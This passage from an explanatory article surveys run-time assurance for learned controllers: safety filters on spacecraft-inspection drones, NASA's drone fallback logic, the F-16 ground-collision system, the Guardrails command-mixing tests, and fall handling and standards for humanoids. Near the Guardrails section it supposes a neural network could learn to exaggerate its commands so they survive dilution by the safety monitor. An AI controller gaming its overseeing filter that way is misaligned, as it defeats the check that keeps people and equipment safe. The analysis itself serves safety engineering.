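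A separate mathematical analysis of the network shows why a backup was needed. It confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. But it also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended. An ordinary test might never have included that exact situation.

### Spacecraft controllers on laboratory drones

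The US Air Force Research Laboratory used small drones to test neural networks intended for spacecraft. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train the networks to fly around another spacecraft and inspect 99 points on its surface. The drones then imitated the spacecraft's movements on a reduced scale in a caged laboratory.

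A safety filter based on barrier functions corrected the networks' commands. One of its rules ensures that the spacecraft can always brake before a collision, as the delivery robot's barrier does. Another caps the speed at 0.2 m/s plus a small amount for each metre of distance. When the two centres are 20 m apart, the braking rule alone would allow an approach at about 1.25 m/s, but the speed cap allows only 0.24 m/s. The filter may therefore intervene long before a collision is close.

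In six runs, the network and filter used simulated positions, and the drone only followed the resulting path. Three of these runs were then repeated with the drone's measured position fed back into the software. The filter was on in six of the nine runs. Two of those six used a simple controller, designed to steer straight into the other spacecraft, in place of the network.

The clearest result came from that deliberate attack, in which the controller aimed for a full collision. With simulated positions, the filter held the simulated spacecraft at the 10 m collision boundary, though the drone following it strayed slightly inside. With measured positions, both went inside the boundary, but the filter kept them near it and prevented the full collision. Dunlap and colleagues suggest a filter with a margin for disturbances, which this one lacked.

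When paired with a network, the filter often intervened to enforce the speed limits. This saved fuel but stopped the network from inspecting every point. Dunlap and colleagues had trained the network without the safety rules, so the network and the filter had different objectives.

Noisy measurements also pushed the drone towards the laboratory wall in two runs, one with the filter and one without. The spacecraft filter had no rule about walls, but a second filter, designed for the drone's dynamics, prevented the crash. A spacecraft in orbit has no walls around it. Nine runs from one starting position are too few to estimate a failure rate.

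### Choosing between hovering and landing

Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe a much longer series of tests at NASA in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. They used a run-time assurance system to protect a commercial autopilot on an eight-rotor drone. For the first 61 flights, the system only recorded what it would have done, and for the next 54 it could take over.

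The drone hovers if an obstacle is within 50 feet and flies to an assigned landing place if it loses its radio link. It lands immediately if its battery has less than 200 seconds of flight left or its navigation fails.

The navigation rule is a kind of uncertainty trigger, based on the number of satellites in view and a measure of uncertainty in the drone's horizontal position. This is uncertainty about the drone's state, not about a policy's competence, and the fallback suits it. Because hovering needs a good position estimate, the software permits hovering only when navigation is healthy, but it permits landing in any condition.

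If several hazards occur at once, immediate landing has the highest priority and hovering the lowest. This ranking is reasonable at an empty test range, where the buildings and crowds were virtual, but over a real crowd an immediate landing could be the most dangerous option. For some faults, the system estimates the probability that a falling drone would cause a casualty, but a navigation failure always leads to an immediate landing.

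After each intervention in these tests, the pilot took control, flew past the hazard and restarted the automatic flight. The tests therefore show that the system can choose and start a response, but not that it could finish a trip by itself.

### Overriding a pilot

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system has the longest record of the six. It lets the pilot fly until a collision with the ground is imminent, then rolls the wings level and pulls up, as in the 2016 rescue described earlier. It returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain.

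The unverified controller in this case is a human pilot, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the system contains no machine learning. The system's service record is strong evidence that a simple, danger-triggered override can work outside a laboratory, but weaker evidence that one would work with a learned controller. A trained pilot rarely flies towards the ground by mistake, whereas a faulty network might do so many times an hour, so the override would have to step in far more often. The hazard is also unusually easy to define because terrain is stationary.

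A full takeover can be disruptive, so Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gradual one. Their system, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if the backup took over now. The software finds h by simulating the backup manoeuvre. The constant β sets how late the backup starts to have an effect. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the safe set, h is 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

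For the delivery robot, h would be the distance left to the obstacle after an emergency stop. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s, 1.5 m from an obstacle, and the backup would brake at 2 m/s². Then h is 0.5 m, and if β is 2 per metre, λ is 0.37. If the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², the command is 0.63 × 1 − 0.37 × 2 = −0.1 m/s², which is very light braking. With β at 0.5 per metre and the same speed, the backup would already reduce the acceleration to 0.6 m/s² when the robot is 5 m from the obstacle.

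Guardrails is a shield but not strictly a safety filter, because near a limit it mixes the backup controller's command with the pilot's even if the pilot's command is safe. It has the advantage of needing only a simulation of the backup at each step, with no optimisation.

The team tested it in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Pilots deliberately tried to break through an altitude floor and ceiling, cross a virtual fence and exceed a limit on g-force. Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 tests succeeded. If the tests were independent, this result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19%.

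Success here also allows for small violations. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the simplified model did not capture the full response of the real aircraft. When a pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as λ rose and fell. Giving the backup more authority would reduce the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

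VISTA can also fly under an AI pilot, and Guardrails could supervise one, but these tests used only human pilots. A network might exploit the mixing in ways a human would not, for example by learning to exaggerate its commands so that they still have the desired effect once diluted.

### When stopping makes a robot fall

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep it flying. Legged robots such as humanoids and quadrupeds have a similar problem because they need continuous active control to stay balanced, as Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* explains. If the power goes off, the joints may go limp and the robot can collapse.

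Freezing the joints is not always safe either. A walking robot that suddenly becomes rigid keeps its momentum and can tip over its toes. In a simple model that treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, it stays up only if

v × √(h/g) < d

In this formula, v is the robot's speed, h is now the height of its centre of mass, g is gravitational acceleration, and d is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the toes. With h = 0.8 m and d = 12 cm, the robot can freeze safely below about 0.42 m/s. At 1 m/s, d would have to be 29 cm, which is longer than most feet. The robot must therefore take at least one more step at that speed, and some controller must keep balancing it while it stops.

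Stopping a walking humanoid because a person has come close could increase the danger to that person if stopping makes the robot fall. A 60 kg humanoid walking at 0.5 m/s has a kinetic energy of 7.5 joules. If it falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.6 m, it releases about 350 joules, nearly 50 times as much.

A monitor that guards against falls also has little time to react. In the same model, with no correction from the ankles, a robot that starts 1 cm off balance is 3 cm off after half a second and 17 cm off after a second. Several of the uncertainty estimators described earlier take at least half a second per decision. They might still be fast enough for deciding whether a humanoid should continue its task, if a separate controller keeps it upright.

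One alternative is for the robot to lower itself in a controlled way. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the latest humanoid from Agility Robotics drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This is a response to danger, triggered by a nearby person. Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass and reduces the height it can fall from, but it takes time. If detection takes 0.2 seconds, kneeling takes one second and the person approaches at 1.5 m/s, the robot has to detect them at least 1.8 m away to kneel in time.

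### Learned recovery and softer falls

Two research systems use learned policies as the backup. *Agile But Safe* (2024) gives a four-legged robot one policy for running fast and another for recovery. A network estimates whether the fast policy is heading for a collision, and the recovery policy takes over when the estimated danger is too high. Like the learned score in TAIL-Safe, this trigger relies on an estimated boundary between safe and unsafe that has not been proven correct.

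The recovery policy also has to keep the robot balanced while it slows down or turns, which a simple braking rule cannot do. A learned backup is therefore attractive, but nobody can fully verify it either, which removes much of the reason for having a backup. The researchers tested the system on a real quadruped, but only in research trials.

*SafeFall* (2025) monitors a humanoid's movements and predicts when a fall is unavoidable. A protective policy then takes over and tries to land the robot in a way that spares its fragile parts. The trigger is again danger, but the robot is already outside its recoverable set, so the system can only reduce the damage. The laboratory tests used a Unitree G1, the same model that climbed stairs without a safety filter after CBF-RL training.

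A false alarm can turn a stumble into a deliberate fall. Suppose a robot stumbles 1,000 times and would fall 50 times. A predictor that catches 90% of the falls and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other stumbles would soften 45 falls and cause 19 new ones. If a softened fall does more than about 70% of the damage of an ordinary one, the system would increase the total damage to the robot. Protecting the robot may also endanger people, since the landing that best protects its head could be towards someone standing nearby.

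### Standards for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is a committee draft, so its requirements can still change. It covers robots with actively controlled stability in industrial environments, whether they move on legs, wheels or anything else. A humanoid in a home or a legged delivery robot on a public pavement would be outside its scope. DIN, the German standards body, lists further exclusions, such as freezers, explosive surroundings and dangerous loads like molten metal. A European version has been in preparation since January 2026.

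China has moved faster. Beijing Daily's *From "Each in Their Own Terms" to "One Comparable Yardstick"* (2026) reports that the country's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. They require a robot to update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds.

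The speed limit makes a bump less harmful and gives the robot more time to react, but it does not remove the need for a controlled stop. In the pendulum example, a humanoid moving at 0.5 m/s would need 14 cm in front of its centre of mass to freeze safely, more than the 12 cm it had. Fast updates help the robot balance, but they don't show whether a learned policy has chosen a sensible action.

Most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) concentrated on physical safety, and standards were among the less common subjects.

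Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* that Agility was the first to adopt Halos, Nvidia's set of safety hardware, software and inspection services. Agility's humanoids work in factories and warehouses for customers including Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm.

Halos can add cameras outside the robot, which could detect a person before they come around the corner and give the robot time to kneel. It also includes a laboratory that prepares products for certification by independent safety bodies. Certification could establish that a safety function reacts in time and keeps working despite hardware faults. Companies would have to publish records of stops, falls and false alarms, along with hours worked, to show how often a working humanoid needs that function or falls because of it.
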